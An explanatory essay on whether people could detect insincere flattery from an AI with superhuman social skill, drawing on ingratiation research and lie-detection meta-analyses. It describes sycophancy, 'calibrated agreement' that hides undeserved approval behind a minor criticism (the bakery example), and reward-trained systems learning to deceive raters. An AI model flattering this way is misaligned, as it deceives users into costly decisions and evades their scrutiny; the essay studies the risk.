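# Whether people could detect insincere flattery from an AI with superhuman social skill

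## Background: flattery, suspicion and what detecting insincerity means

Flattery is praise that someone gives in order to be liked, usually because they hope to gain something. People have a partial defence against it. When they suspect that a speaker wants something, they often give the praise less weight, and they can end up liking an obvious flatterer less than before. That defence may depend on flatterers being clumsy. An AI system that could tell how much praise a particular person would find believable, and kept to that amount, might arouse no suspicion. No one has yet tested such a system, so it is not known whether people could detect its insincerity. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on lying, studies of employees and company directors who flatter, and trials with chatbots whose flattery was cruder.

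Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for its opinion of a plan to open a second bakery. The assistant replies that the location looks good, that the estimate for staff costs is probably ten per cent too low, and that a weekend market stall would be a sensible trial. It concludes that the plan is sound. But the rent would use up the profits of both shops, and the assistant would have pointed this out to a user who was looking for reasons to drop the idea. Its approval is undeserved, but doesn't look like flattery because the reply is measured and includes a real criticism.

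### What makes praise insincere

Social psychologists treat flattery as a form of ingratiation, meaning behaviour intended to make a particular person like you, usually to get something from them. Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* lists other forms, including doing favours, showing loyalty, and talking about things two people have in common. None of these is suspect in itself. Helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if the helper plans to ask for the friend's car afterwards, but the friend sees the same behaviour as if the helper were simply being helpful.

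Flattery need not be false, either. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) defines it as compliments and praise, "whether accurate or not", designed to win liking for personal gain. An employee who praises the boss's excellent speech, but would have praised a dreadful one too, is flattering the boss with a true statement. So checking whether praise is accurate does not settle whether it is sincere. Praise is insincere when the speaker gives it because it will please, and would give it whether or not the listener deserved it.

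AI researchers use the word sycophancy for the tendency of a language model (the kind of system behind most chatbots) to agree with, praise or validate users more than the facts or merits support. Sycophancy is a pattern across many replies, so a single reply from a sycophantic model may be accurate, as the employee's compliment was.

Eylon and Heyd, in *Flattery*, trace the word to an act of flattening or smoothing and say that modern moral philosophy ignores the subject completely. In the everyday sense, a person speaks insincerely when they say what they do not believe. This definition is hard to apply to a language model because people dispute whether such systems believe or intend anything. It also excludes human flatterers who have come to believe their own flattery. According to Vonk's entry, many ingratiators do not notice that they are ingratiating themselves and feel that they and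 the other person simply get on well. Edward Jones, the social psychologist whose 1964 book launched research on ingratiation, saw this as a kind of conspiracy in which one party wants something, the other is glad to hear good things, and neither has much reason to look closely.

A counterfactual definition avoids the problem by making sincerity depend on whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the listener had hoped for the opposite. For example, two users might present the same bakery plan and the same accounts, but one longs to open the shop and the other wants grounds for talking a business partner out of it. A sincere adviser gives both the same verdict, though perhaps in a different tone, as a considerate doctor might speak more gently to a frightened patient without changing the diagnosis. If the verdict changes with what the user hopes to hear, that hope produced part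 of it, and to that extent the approval is insincere, whatever is or is not going on inside the speaker.

Let *V*(*m*, *h*) be the verdict a speaker gives on a plan with merits *m* to a listener with hopes *h*. Sincerity requires that the verdict not depend on the listener's hopes, so *V*(*m*, *h*) = *V*(*m*, *h*′) for any two hopes *h* and *h*′. The verdict must also be worse for a bad plan than for a good one, because a system that praised every plan to every user would satisfy the first condition. Most real speakers are probably moved partly by the merits and partly by the listener's hopes, which makes insincerity a matter of degree.

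The definition is easier to apply to a machine than to a human adviser. A researcher can give a model the same plan in two separate conversations, change only what the user appears to want, and compare the replies, whereas a human adviser would remember the first conversation. An ordinary user sees only one reply and has to guess what the model would have said if they had seemed to want something different.

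Detecting insincerity means guessing correctly, more often than chance, whether praise is sincere. Someone who dismisses all praise will never fall for a flatterer, but they are not detecting insincerity, because they dismiss deserved praise too.

### The ingratiator's dilemma

Fisher's (1982) *Effects of the Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure Upon Attribution of Attractive Qualities* summarises an argument from Jones's 1964 book: the more an ingratiator depends on another person, the more likely it is that friendly gestures, such as confiding in them, will look like ingratiation and backfire. The people with the most reason to please are therefore the least convincing when they try, a problem Jones called the "ingratiator's dilemma". Inverse's *Sucking Up to Your Boss Has Big Workplace Consequences, Warn Scientists* dates the term to 1990.

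Management researchers have since given the phrase a slightly different meaning. In *Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016), a study of company directors, the dilemma is that high-status people, who are the most worth influencing, tend to be the hardest to ingratiate oneself with. *How expert schmoozers trick themselves into liking their target* (Fradera, 2016) adds the usual explanation, that people at the top have had plenty of practice at spotting flatterers. In Jones's version, the suspicion comes from the speaker's visible need, which a listener can notice without special skill, whereas in the later version it comes from the listener's experience with human flatterers, which might not carry over to an AI. It is also unclear how much need users see in an assistant, since the company behind it depends on their business but the assistant itself may not strike them as wanting anything.

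Suspicion is only one of the ways in which a listener can explain a compliment. Fisher sets out five explanations from a 1973 review by Jones and Camille Wortman, each with a different effect on how much the listener likes the speaker:

- The speaker is trying to manipulate me. Liking falls below where it started.
- The speaker says nice things to everyone. The compliment has little effect.
- The occasion called for a compliment. Again there is little effect.
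- The speaker is fibbing to be kind. Liking may rise slightly.
- The speaker means it. Liking rises, which is what the flatterer was after.

Most chatbot users will recognise the second and third of these. They can easily attribute an assistant's routine praise to its manner. A more skilful flatterer would try to move the listener towards the last explanation, and writing on flattery between people offers plenty of advice on how to do this. Jones and Wortman recommended compliments that are specific and discerning, and that seem to respond to the person more than to the situation. Fisher notes that a decade earlier, Jones, Jones and Gergen (1963) had cited evidence that an ingratiator sometimes does better to avoid servile agreement. JoVE, which publishes science teaching videos, describes the tactic of agreeing on the important issues while disagreeing on minor ones, and advises praising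 people in areas where they want approval but lack full confidence.

The reply about the bakery follows this advice closely. It concedes a point on staff costs and approves the decision the user cares about. This technique can be called calibrated agreement, meaning agreement mixed with enough criticism and restraint to remain believable. It depends on tailoring, or adjusting what one says to what one knows or infers about the listener, because the right amount of criticism for one person will be too much or too little for another.

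### Suspicion from cues and suspicion from motives

Psychologists use the term "discounting" for giving praise less weight because the speaker may have a reason to offer it other than its truth. Two different kinds of evidence can lead a listener to do this.

Cue-based discounting relies on cues, which are features of the speaker's words or behaviour that differ between sincere and insincere statements. Examples are overly lavish praise and an opinion that reverses as soon as the listener frowns. In motive-based discounting, the listener uses what they know about the speaker's situation. A customer who knows that a shop assistant earns commission can discount a compliment on a jacket however natural it sounds.

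Discounting by motive and detecting a cue often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. In Vonk's experiments on what she named the "slime effect", people judged someone who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates to be extremely dislikeable. Pleasantness towards superiors was enough to make people suspect an ulterior motive. That is discounting by motive, because the behaviour was ordinary friendliness and only the recipient's status made it suspect. Unpleasantness towards subordinates then confirmed the suspicion. This was a cue that a more careful flatterer would have avoided giving.

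A flatterer who made no mistakes would give no cues of insincerity, but listeners could still know its motive. A user can learn from a newspaper that a company profits when people enjoy its assistant, even if they find no flaw in the assistant's replies. This is the main reason to doubt that people would be defenceless against a flatterer this skilled.

The remaining protection, though, only lowers the weight users give to praise in general. The company has the same commercial interest whether the assistant praises a good plan or a bad one, so users cannot tell the plans apart by knowing about that interest. In the terms used earlier, motive supports discounting but gives little help with detection.

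Suspicion of flattery also depends on whether a person is its target or an observer watching someone else be flattered. Rogers and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, conclude that observers are more suspicious because they attend to what the flatterer stands to gain, while targets enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed and often fail to scrutinise the motive. Those findings come from experiments and workplace studies of people flattering people. If they carry over to machines, private use of an assistant looks like an unfavourable setting for detecting insincerity, since the user is the target and there is usually no observer.

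### Where the question arises in AI safety

Part of the interest in this question comes from a debate about why people behave decently and whether machines would. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, hypothesizes that the human brain has an innate drive called Approval Reward, which makes you feel good when another person seems pleased and bad when they seem displeased. It works most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. The response then spreads to situations where you are alone and only imagine what someone would think, which, on this account, is why people take pride in following norms when no one is watching.

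Byrnes contrasts this with the way engineers usually reward machines. If an owner secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot is seen following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to end up with a desire to be noticed following the rules, and a deceptive streak underneath. By the same reasoning, a system rewarded for pleasing its users would come to want to seem agreeable and helpful, and would care about being sincere only to the extent that users could tell the difference.

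According to Byrnes, whether a future AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do whatever people can do) would have something like Approval Reward depends on its design. Language models show some of the behaviour because they learned by imitating people, and Byrnes declines to say whether this would survive as the models become more powerful. Agents that learn by trial and error from a reward signal would lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately put it in, which nobody yet knows how to do.

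Byrnes briefly mentions that most people are imperfect at hiding their true intentions, and that this probably plays a small part in how Approval Reward works in humans. If others can sometimes detect people's intentions, having good ones is a fairly easy way to appear to have them. A commenter on the post went further, arguing that Approval Reward seems hard to game because people cannot edit their own minds and because "other people are hard to fool". The commenter gave the example of fake billionaires, who are usually found out and then lose the approval they wanted.

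The example is weaker than it looks because fake billionaires who are never found out don't get counted as fakes, so the known cases overstate how often exposure happens. Other people can also check a claim to be rich against bank records and unpaid bills, but they can't check approval of a business plan until somebody tries the plan. The commenter also had doubts, and asked whether an AGI might find clever ways to fool people for more approval. The commenter compared this to a well-known case in which a simulated robot arm, trained on human ratings, learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

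Byrnes replied with "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI", but admitted having no proof that it must fail. One concern is that, besides quiet pride, the drive produces a wish to impress real people in the future, which a capable system could pursue by planning and manipulation. So the claim that people are hard to fool supports some of the hope placed in approval as a motive, and that claim is based on experience with human deceivers.

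An AI with superhuman social skill would be better than any human at predicting what a given listener will believe and enjoy. It might do this by fairly ordinary means, such as drawing on a long record of what the person has said and practicing on an enormous number of conversations. This power is much weaker than mind control, because the system would still only be choosing words, and the user with the bakery plan could still show the accounts to an accountant. Its predictions would also be imperfect, since people's reactions vary with their mood and with things no assistant could know. A flatterer that never makes a mistake is a limiting case. How close a system must come to it to go undetected depends on how much insincerity people can catch in the first place, and in laboratory studies people are poor at catching ordinary human liars.

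## Laboratory tests of lie detection

Psychologists have tested lie detection in hundreds of experiments, most of which follow the same plan. A researcher records volunteers on video making short statements, some true and some false, on topics such as their opinions or an event they have just seen. Other volunteers watch the recordings and judge which speakers are lying. These judges usually have never met the speakers, cannot question them, and must answer immediately. Half of the statements are normally lies, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

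*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 published and unpublished reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges in total. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 statements, each just under a minute long and from a different speaker. Overall, the judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 61% of the truthful statements and 47% of the lies. Results varied little from study to study. One group of judges averaged 73%, but Bond and DePaulo attributed the occasional high score to chance, because the extreme results came from studies with few judgments.

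For every 100 true statements and 100 lies, the judgments came out roughly like this:

| | Judged true | Judged a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true statements | 61 | 39 |
| 100 lies | 53 | 47 |

The judges accepted 114 of the 200 statements, or 57%, although only half were true. This tendency to judge more statements honest than are is called truth bias. It explains why the judges did better on truths than on lies, but it is separate from skill, since someone who believed everybody would score 100% on truths and zero on lies. The evidence of skill is that the judges believed truths more often than lies, by only eight percentage points.

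Studies differed more in how suspicious the judges were than in how well they could tell lies from truths. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to mistake more of the truths for lies (the correlation between the two accuracy rates was −0.53).

Bond and DePaulo warn against treating people's ability to detect lies as negligible. Judgments of truths and lies differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger effect than most that social psychologists study. But for a user assessing a single reply, 54% accuracy is close to guessing.

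Some conditions affected accuracy, but only slightly. Judges who saw silent video scored 50.5%, while judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who could see and hear the speaker. This suggests that reading a chatbot's reply as text does not put a person at much of a disadvantage. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest on video, whether or not they were lying, although they sounded no different. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who worry about their credibility start to look like the stereotype of a nervous liar. The ingratiator's dilemma may work partly through such visible signs of need, which a text assistant cannot show because it has no face.

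Taking part in the conversation increased judges' truth bias. Judges who were talking to the speaker called about 65% of statements true, compared with about 56% when the speaker was talking to someone else, and they were no better at telling truths from lies. Users of an AI assistant are always talking directly to the speaker, as those judges were.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

Researchers have offered two explanations for these poor results. One is that judges may look for the wrong things. In a survey across 58 countries about how liars behave, the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact, which is not a valid sign of lying. The other is that lying may produce so few reliable signs that even a well-informed judge would struggle to detect it. If people use the wrong cues, teaching them the right ones could protect them from flattery, but if good cues hardly exist,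 a flatterer may escape notice without being especially skilled.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study how people judge things from uncertain evidence, as a doctor does from symptoms. The model treats accuracy, here the correlation between judges' verdicts and the truth, as a product:

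accuracy = *R*(lying) × *R*(judgment) × *G*

*R*(lying) measures how well the speakers' observable behaviour predicts whether they are lying. *R*(judgment) measures how well the same behaviour predicts the judges' verdicts, and it falls if judges apply their own standards inconsistently. *G* is the match between the two sets of predictions, so it would be low if judges relied on the wrong cues. Pooling many studies, Hartwig and Bond arrived at these values:

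0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The cues judges use closely match the cues that indicate lying, but those cues are poor. A course that corrected every mistaken idea judges had about cues would raise *G* to 1, but would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to about 0.23. If the judges also became perfectly consistent, accuracy would reach 0.36, the most that the information in the speakers' behaviour allows. Lens-model studies of other kinds of judgment have found an average accuracy of 0.56, with cues that together correlate at 0.80 with the right answer.

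Other results in the same paper are consistent with this. Across 57 cues, the more strongly a behaviour was associated with lying, the more strongly it was associated with judges' suspicions (a correlation of 0.59). The correlation was 0.72 in 25 samples where researchers had measured both in the same speakers. People's stated beliefs were a bad guide to how they judged speakers. A speaker's lack of eye contact influenced their verdicts only weakly, while seeming incompetent or ambivalent influenced them strongly.

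One weakness is that Hartwig and Bond had to infer *G* from the other three figures. Their calculation assumes that what the cues don't explain about lying is unrelated to what they don't explain about the verdicts. If the two had a small correlation, of the size found in other fields, *G* would be between 0.73 and 0.86. Mistaken beliefs could then play a somewhat larger part, though weak cues would still be the main limit on accuracy.

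Timothy Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, notes that cues often predict lying rather well within a single experiment, but the useful cues change from one study to the next, and some reverse direction. A 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond found that the cues in an average study could together classify about 68% of statements correctly. Levine thinks that much of this apparent success comes from fitting a statistical model to the peculiarities of one set of recordings. Estimates for particular cues have also shrunk as evidence has accumulated. The difference in vocal pitch between lies and truths was more than two standard deviations in a 1981 meta-analysis, but only about a fifth of a standard deviation in 2003.

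If a lie leaves traces specific to the speaker and the occasion, a listener could learn them only from examples already known to be honest or dishonest. Users rarely have such examples of an assistant's praise. If a flatterer's behaviour gave no cues, *R*(lying) would be zero, so accuracy would also be zero, however good the judge.

### Differences between speakers

In a second meta-analysis, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo found that judges hardly differ in their ability to detect lies, whereas speakers differ much more in how honest they seem. Whether a judge believes a statement therefore depends more on the speaker than on the judge.

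Professional experience does not seem to change this. The 2006 data included 2,842 people whose work should have given them practice at detecting lies, among them police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. They did no better than ordinary volunteers when both groups judged the same statements. This is a reason to doubt the common belief that senior people learn to spot flatterers from long exposure to them, although none of these professionals was judging praise of themselves.

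In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine describes the differences between speakers as differences in "honest demeanor", an overall impression that 11 behaviours and impressions contribute to. This demeanor has little to do with actual honesty. Some people seem sincere when they lie, and others raise doubts when they tell the truth.

Most people can alter their demeanour only a little, so an unlucky manner gives some liars away and makes some honest people seem dishonest. A language model can write in almost any manner, and its developers can find out which one users trust. The figures Hartwig and Bond collected give some idea of what users would trust. Judges tended to believe speakers who seemed competent (the correlation with suspicion was −0.59), cooperative (−0.41) and plausible (−0.47), and who gave plenty of detail (−0.37). Chatbots already routinely write fluent, detailed and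 cooperative replies. Yet in the three small samples where researchers had checked, seeming competent had almost no relation to whether speakers were lying (−0.02).

The same table also covers ingratiation. In two samples totalling 133 speakers, judges were less suspicious of those who seemed ingratiating (−0.26). But in four other samples, totalling 64 speakers, ingratiating behaviour had no relation to lying, so it was not a good reason to trust them. These samples are too small to support strong conclusions, and the judges usually didn't know what the speakers wanted. In an office or a shop, where the listener can see what the flatterer hopes to get, the same behaviour might well look more suspicious.

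### Confidence, training and questioning

People cannot tell from their own confidence whether they have judged correctly. A 1997 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between confidence and accuracy. A user's certainty that an assistant is sincere, or that they would notice if it were not, is therefore very little evidence that they are right. Hartwig and Bond report one faint sign that people distinguished lies from truths, which is that they felt more confident after watching a true statement than after watching a lie, whether they judged it true or false.

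Training has improved lie detection only slightly. Levine reviews three meta-analyses, all of which found that trained judges did better than untrained ones. In the earliest, accuracy was 58% with training and 54% without. The gains came on lies. In one set of averages, accuracy rose from 49% to 55% on lies but slipped from 58% to 56% on truths. Much of the effect may come from training making judges more cynical.

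In 2005, Levine and colleagues compared training in lie detection with a placebo, a course in cues that had nothing to do with lying. In one comparison, untrained judges scored 50%, judges given the placebo scored 56%, and judges taught cues that did distinguish the lies in those particular recordings scored 58%. Both kinds of training made people more likely to call a statement a lie. Public warnings about AI flattery could similarly make users trust all praise less without helping them tell which praise is insincere.

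Using AI to detect lies has not yet helped much either. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were being honest. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, on statements about how people felt towards their friends. According to MSUToday (2025), Markowitz meant the work partly as a caution to professionals who use language models to detect lies. Gemini 1.5 Flash is far behind current models, so the result is a poor guide to what an AI judge could now do. A stronger model might combine weak cues more consistently than people can, though it would still need some cues to be present.

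Active questioning looks more promising than passive watching. Levine cites a 2014 field experiment in which security agents at international airports screened mock passengers. Agents trained to look for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, while agents who questioned passengers and focused on what they said caught about two-thirds.

Interviewers can also provoke cues by withholding evidence. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which thieves and innocent people had all touched a briefcase. When the interviewer first revealed that their fingerprints were on it, everyone had a plausible explanation. When the interviewer didn't mention the fingerprints and asked whether they had touched a briefcase, the thieves often denied having been near it.

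A user with a bakery plan could do something similar by asking about the plan without showing any wish to open the shop. A flatterer would then lack the information it needs to tailor its praise. This may be difficult, because people reveal their hopes in how they phrase a question, and an assistant may remember earlier conversations.

### Truth as the default

Levine has drawn many of these findings together in truth-default theory. Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* opens with the basic idea that people presume honesty when they communicate. Because most people tell the truth most of the time, this presumption is usually correct and saves much effort, but it also leaves people open to the occasional lie.

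On this theory, listeners often do not consider that they might be being deceived until something prompts them to. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) lists the main prompts that Levine proposes, including an apparent motive to lie, behaviour that fits the stereotype of a liar, contradictions within the message or with what the listener knows, and information from a third party. Calibrated agreement would avoid the prompts that come from the speaker's behaviour, but the motive could still prompt suspicion if the listener thought of it.

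Laboratory judges know to look for lies because the experimenter has told them that some of the speakers are lying. Someone using an AI assistant is usually thinking about the answer to their question, not about whether the assistant is sincere. Bond and DePaulo accept that their figures may understate how readily people believe one another in daily life. If so, ordinary users would catch less than 47% of comparable lies.

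Levine also proposes that accuracy settles just above 50% because a small number of people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away, while most others lie well enough that judges can only guess. If judges were always right about 8 speakers in every 100 and guessed about the other 92, they would average 54%. A highly skilled flatterer would not be among the 8, so on this account people would lose their small advantage over chance. The average alone is not enough to confirm this explanation, since a faint cue spread evenly over all speakers would produce the same figure.

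In a rival account, Chris Street explains truth bias as a sensible guess. When listeners lack good evidence about a particular statement, they rely on what they know about statements in general, most of which are honest. If he is right, people who learn that assistants often flatter should become more willing to doubt an assistant's praise.

The 54% figure also depends on how the experimenters mix truths and lies. Since judges do better on truths, their overall score rises as the share of truths rises, even if their skill stays the same. Hee Sun Park and Levine express this in a simple model:

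overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

In the 2006 figures, judges score 54% when half the statements are true and half are lies. The same judges would score about 60% if nine statements in ten were true, and about 48% if nine in ten were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory and discusses the implications of the 50–50 mix that experimenters almost always use.

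Few conversations outside a laboratory have that mix. Among friends, enough of the praise may be sincere for a trusting listener to judge it well. With a sycophantic assistant, much of the praise could be undeserved, and the same listener would be right less than 54% of the time. This assumes that people do not adjust to the setting, but they probably do to some extent once they have reason to think that flattery is common.

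### How lies come to light in daily life

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the liar. Park and colleagues (2002) asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence, something they already knew, or a confession. They often found out hours, weeks or months after the lie. Sánchez and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of four such studies, in which 82% of the clues people reported came from outside the liar's behaviour and 17% from the behaviour itself. A later study did not find the same pattern.

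Sánchez and colleagues were concerned that people might try to read behaviour and then forget to mention it when it did not help, so they had participants fill in a survey each time they thought they had caught a lie, for ten weeks. Participants who were already suspicious looked for both behavioural signs and outside information, and the outside information proved more useful. Many of the lies came to light when the participant had not been suspicious.

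Like the cases of fake billionaires, these data exclude lies that nobody discovered, so the studies describe only how people catch lies that leave evidence.

Insincere praise leaves less evidence than most lies. A photograph of a party can contradict someone's claim to have spent Saturday studying, but not an opinion that a business plan is sound. If an AI assistant praised a bakery's business plan and the bakery failed a year later, the owner would know that the assistant had been wrong, but not that it had been insincere, because an honest adviser could have made the same mistake.

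### From lies to praise

Laboratory lies are mostly brief, low in stakes and told by strangers, whereas someone might use one AI assistant for years and risk their savings on its advice. Higher stakes may not change much, since Levine reports that cues predicted lying about equally well whether or not the liars had a strong motive to succeed. Whether the lies concerned facts or feelings also made no difference to how well the cues predicted lying. This matters because insincere praise usually misreports a feeling or an opinion.

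Longer acquaintance with a speaker could help a little. In direct comparisons, judges who had some previous exposure to a speaker were right 56% of the time, against 52% for those who had none. But across the wider set of studies, judges were also more inclined to believe speakers they had seen before. The benefit also presumably depends on having heard the speaker be honest, and a person whose assistant has approved of everything since the first day has no sincere praise to compare the rest with.

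A more important difference is that insincere praise need not be a lie, which in these experiments means a statement the speaker knows to be false. Most theories of cues start from the fear, guilt or mental effort that lying might cause. A flatterer whose praise happens to be true, or who has come to believe it, is not hiding a falsehood. It is unknown whether a language model has any counterpart to these reactions. The two cues with the most consistent support across the meta-analyses, a higher-pitched voice and wider pupils, are absent from text.

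These results suggest that people would be no better at detecting insincere praise than at detecting lies, and they may be worse, since they often want to believe a flatterer. Because the speakers were humans of ordinary ability, the evidence can show how little skill a flatterer might need, but not how a much more capable system would fare over months of conversation.

The 54% figure measures how well people use cues, which are only one of the listener's two grounds for suspicion. It does not test whether people discount what a speaker says because of the speaker's motives, since experimenters normally keep judges from knowing what the speakers stand to gain. Sánchez and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Bond and others that gave some judges this information. Judges who only watched the speakers were right 51% of the time. Judges who also knew the speakers' incentives to lie or tell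 the truth were right 76% of the time, and judges who knew the incentives but did not see the speakers were right 97% of the time. Watching the speakers apparently distracted judges from the incentives, which were better evidence.

People could detect lies so well from speakers' incentives because liars and truth-tellers had different ones, whereas a company wants to please its users whether their plans are good or bad.

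## Flattery with a visible motive: employees and shops

An employee who wants a promotion and a shop that wants a sale both have an obvious reason to please, and this alone can make a listener discount their compliments. In the early 1960s, Jones and colleagues showed this by keeping a speaker's agreeable behaviour the same and varying how much the speaker depended on the listener. People thought less of the dependent speaker. Since the behaviour was the same, the suspicion must have come from the situation rather than from a slip by the speaker.

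It is sensible to suspect praise from someone who stands to gain by giving it. Suppose a manager shows an employee a new office layout, and the employee calls it excellent. The praise probably reflects the layout if the employee is leaving next week. But if the manager is about to decide on the employee's promotion, the employee might have praised almost any layout, so the manager learns little.

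By the same reasoning, criticism is more believable from someone who depends on the listener, because the speaker is taking a risk. This helps explain why a minor criticism, like the one about staff costs in the bakery plan, can make the approval more believable.

### Pleasant to superiors, unpleasant to subordinates

Friendliness towards a superior can arouse suspicion even when nobody mentions a promotion or a favour. Vonk (1999), in *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates*, asked 129 people to rate 20 behaviours directed at either a superior or a subordinate. People rated the likeable behaviours less favourably when they were directed at a superior.

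An example with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable. Suppose half of all employees are kind. Kind employees are pleasant to the boss 90% of the time and the others 80% of the time, since nearly everyone has a reason to be. An observer who sees an employee being pleasant to the boss should raise their estimate of the chance that the employee is kind from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose kind employees are pleasant to subordinates 90% of the time and the others only 30% of the time. An observer who sees an employee being pleasant to a subordinate should raise the estimate from 50% to 75%.

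In this example, the employee's friendliness towards the boss is almost no evidence of kindness because of the motive behind it, but it isn't evidence against the employee either. In *The slime effect*, Vonk (1998) reported the much harsher verdict of "slimy" only for people who were also unpleasant to their subordinates.

With the same invented numbers, an employee who is pleasant to the boss and unpleasant to a subordinate has about a 14% chance of being kind. One who is unpleasant to both has about a 7% chance, so people must mean more by "slimy" than a lack of kindness. An employee who is rude to everyone may just be bad-tempered, while one who is rude only to subordinates can evidently be pleasant and chooses to be when it benefits them.

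Observing how someone speaks to both a superior and a subordinate comes close to the counterfactual test of sincerity. The comparison is imperfect, because the two may deserve different treatment, but it gives an observer some evidence about the speaker that the motive alone cannot provide. The user of a private chat can't make this comparison, because they see only how the AI speaks to them.

### How much obvious flattery loses

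Suspicion would be a strong defence against flattery if it cancelled flattery's effect. The best-known attempt to measure how much suspicion reduces this effect is *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The paper found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance, and a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked him or her.

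*Political Skills which Increase Income*, an annotated bibliography for people who want to earn more in order to give it to charity, reports these effect sizes from the 69 studies that Gordon analysed:

| Tactic | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.31 |
| Agreeing with the listener's opinions | 0.23 |
| Presenting oneself well | 0.15 |
| Several tactics, or a free choice of tactic | 0.10 |
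| Doing favours | 0.05 |

The measure *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that the average flattered person rates the speaker higher than about 62% of unflattered people do. This advantage is modest, though flattery was the most effective tactic on the list.

Self-presentation includes both modesty, which had an effect of 0.77, and self-promotion, which backfired slightly, with an effect of −0.17. This would make sense if people respond best to tactics that do not look self-interested, although each of these narrower figures must rest on only some of the 69 studies.

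According to *Political Skills which Increase Income*, ingratiation worked less well when the target recognised it, but it generally still worked. The summary also reports that flattery was by far the best tactic to use on superiors. This seems at odds with the ingratiator's dilemma, since an employee has an obvious motive for pleasing the boss. However, the comparison is with other tactics aimed at superiors, so it does not show that flattering a superior works better than flattering anyone else.

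In field studies, the average effect of ingratiation was negative, a much worse result for flatterers than in the laboratory. In Gordon's analysis, the setting no longer predicted the size of the effect once transparency was taken into account. Colleagues may resist flattery better than laboratory volunteers because they know how the flatterer normally behaves, which makes the attempt more obvious. They also have more time to notice it than strangers in a short experiment.

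The same bibliography cites contrary field evidence from a 2003 review by Higgins, Judge and Ferris of 23 studies, in which ingratiation had a correlation of 0.23 with career success. The correlation does not show that ingratiation caused the success, because employees may find it easier to be friendly and agreeable to managers who already like them. The two results leave it unclear how well ordinary flattery works in the workplace.

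It is tempting to conclude from the transparency finding that flattery which nobody could recognise would be extremely powerful. Suppose a researcher fitted a straight line to the studies:

effect = *a* − *b* × transparency

At zero transparency, the effect would be *a*, a fixed amount that might be small. The effect should also have a ceiling, because a listener who sees no sign of flattery takes the compliment as sincere. It should then have about the same effect as a sincere compliment in the same words. The undetected flatterer's advantage over an honest speaker is being able to give that compliment when the listener does not deserve it.

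Transparency may not fully explain even the downward slope. The studies also differed in other ways, including the setting, the tactic and the status of the people involved. In some of them, cause and effect could be reversed, since someone who already dislikes a colleague will be quicker to see that colleague's compliments as sucking up. The flatterers were also human, so a prediction about a system that is never transparent would extrapolate beyond the cases researchers have studied.

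A flatterer may also have to please people less to be less obvious. People are more pleased to hear that their plan is brilliant than that it is sound, if they believe it. Calibrated agreement gives up some of that pleasure for credibility. An AI with superhuman social skill might balance the two better than any person could, but that does not mean its influence would be unlimited. Gordon's outcomes were liking and performance ratings, and a user can like an assistant without taking its advice on a lease.

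### The department store's compliments

For a 2010 paper, *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had participants read a leaflet for a new department store that praised their sense of style and eye for fashion. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that participants overwhelmingly recognised this as flattery intended to sell clothes.

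Chan and Sengupta tested whether people still felt some of the pleasure of the compliment after dismissing it. They distinguished explicit attitudes, which people form by deliberate thought and can correct, from implicit attitudes, which arise automatically and outside awareness. To separate the two, they gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, and set no time limit for the others. According to a summary by HKUST, the hurried group rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably.

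So people seem to have taken the compliment fairly well at first and discounted it when they had time to think. This resembles the presumption of honesty in Levine's truth-default theory. It also suggests that discounting flattery because of its motive takes some effort, even when the motive is obvious. Someone reading an assistant's reply quickly and thinking mainly about the bakery may not make that effort.

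In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back to choose three days later. Chan and Sengupta had predicted this, reasoning that the considered judgment would be harder to recall after a delay and the favourable first reaction would have more influence.

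If the stores were otherwise equally attractive, the 54% means that people who had just read the flattery and had every chance to discount it were about as likely to choose the flattering store as the other one. Their suspicion may have cancelled the benefit of the compliment, but it didn't make them avoid the store. In Jones and Wortman's list of explanations, by contrast, a listener who suspects manipulation ends up liking the speaker less than before.

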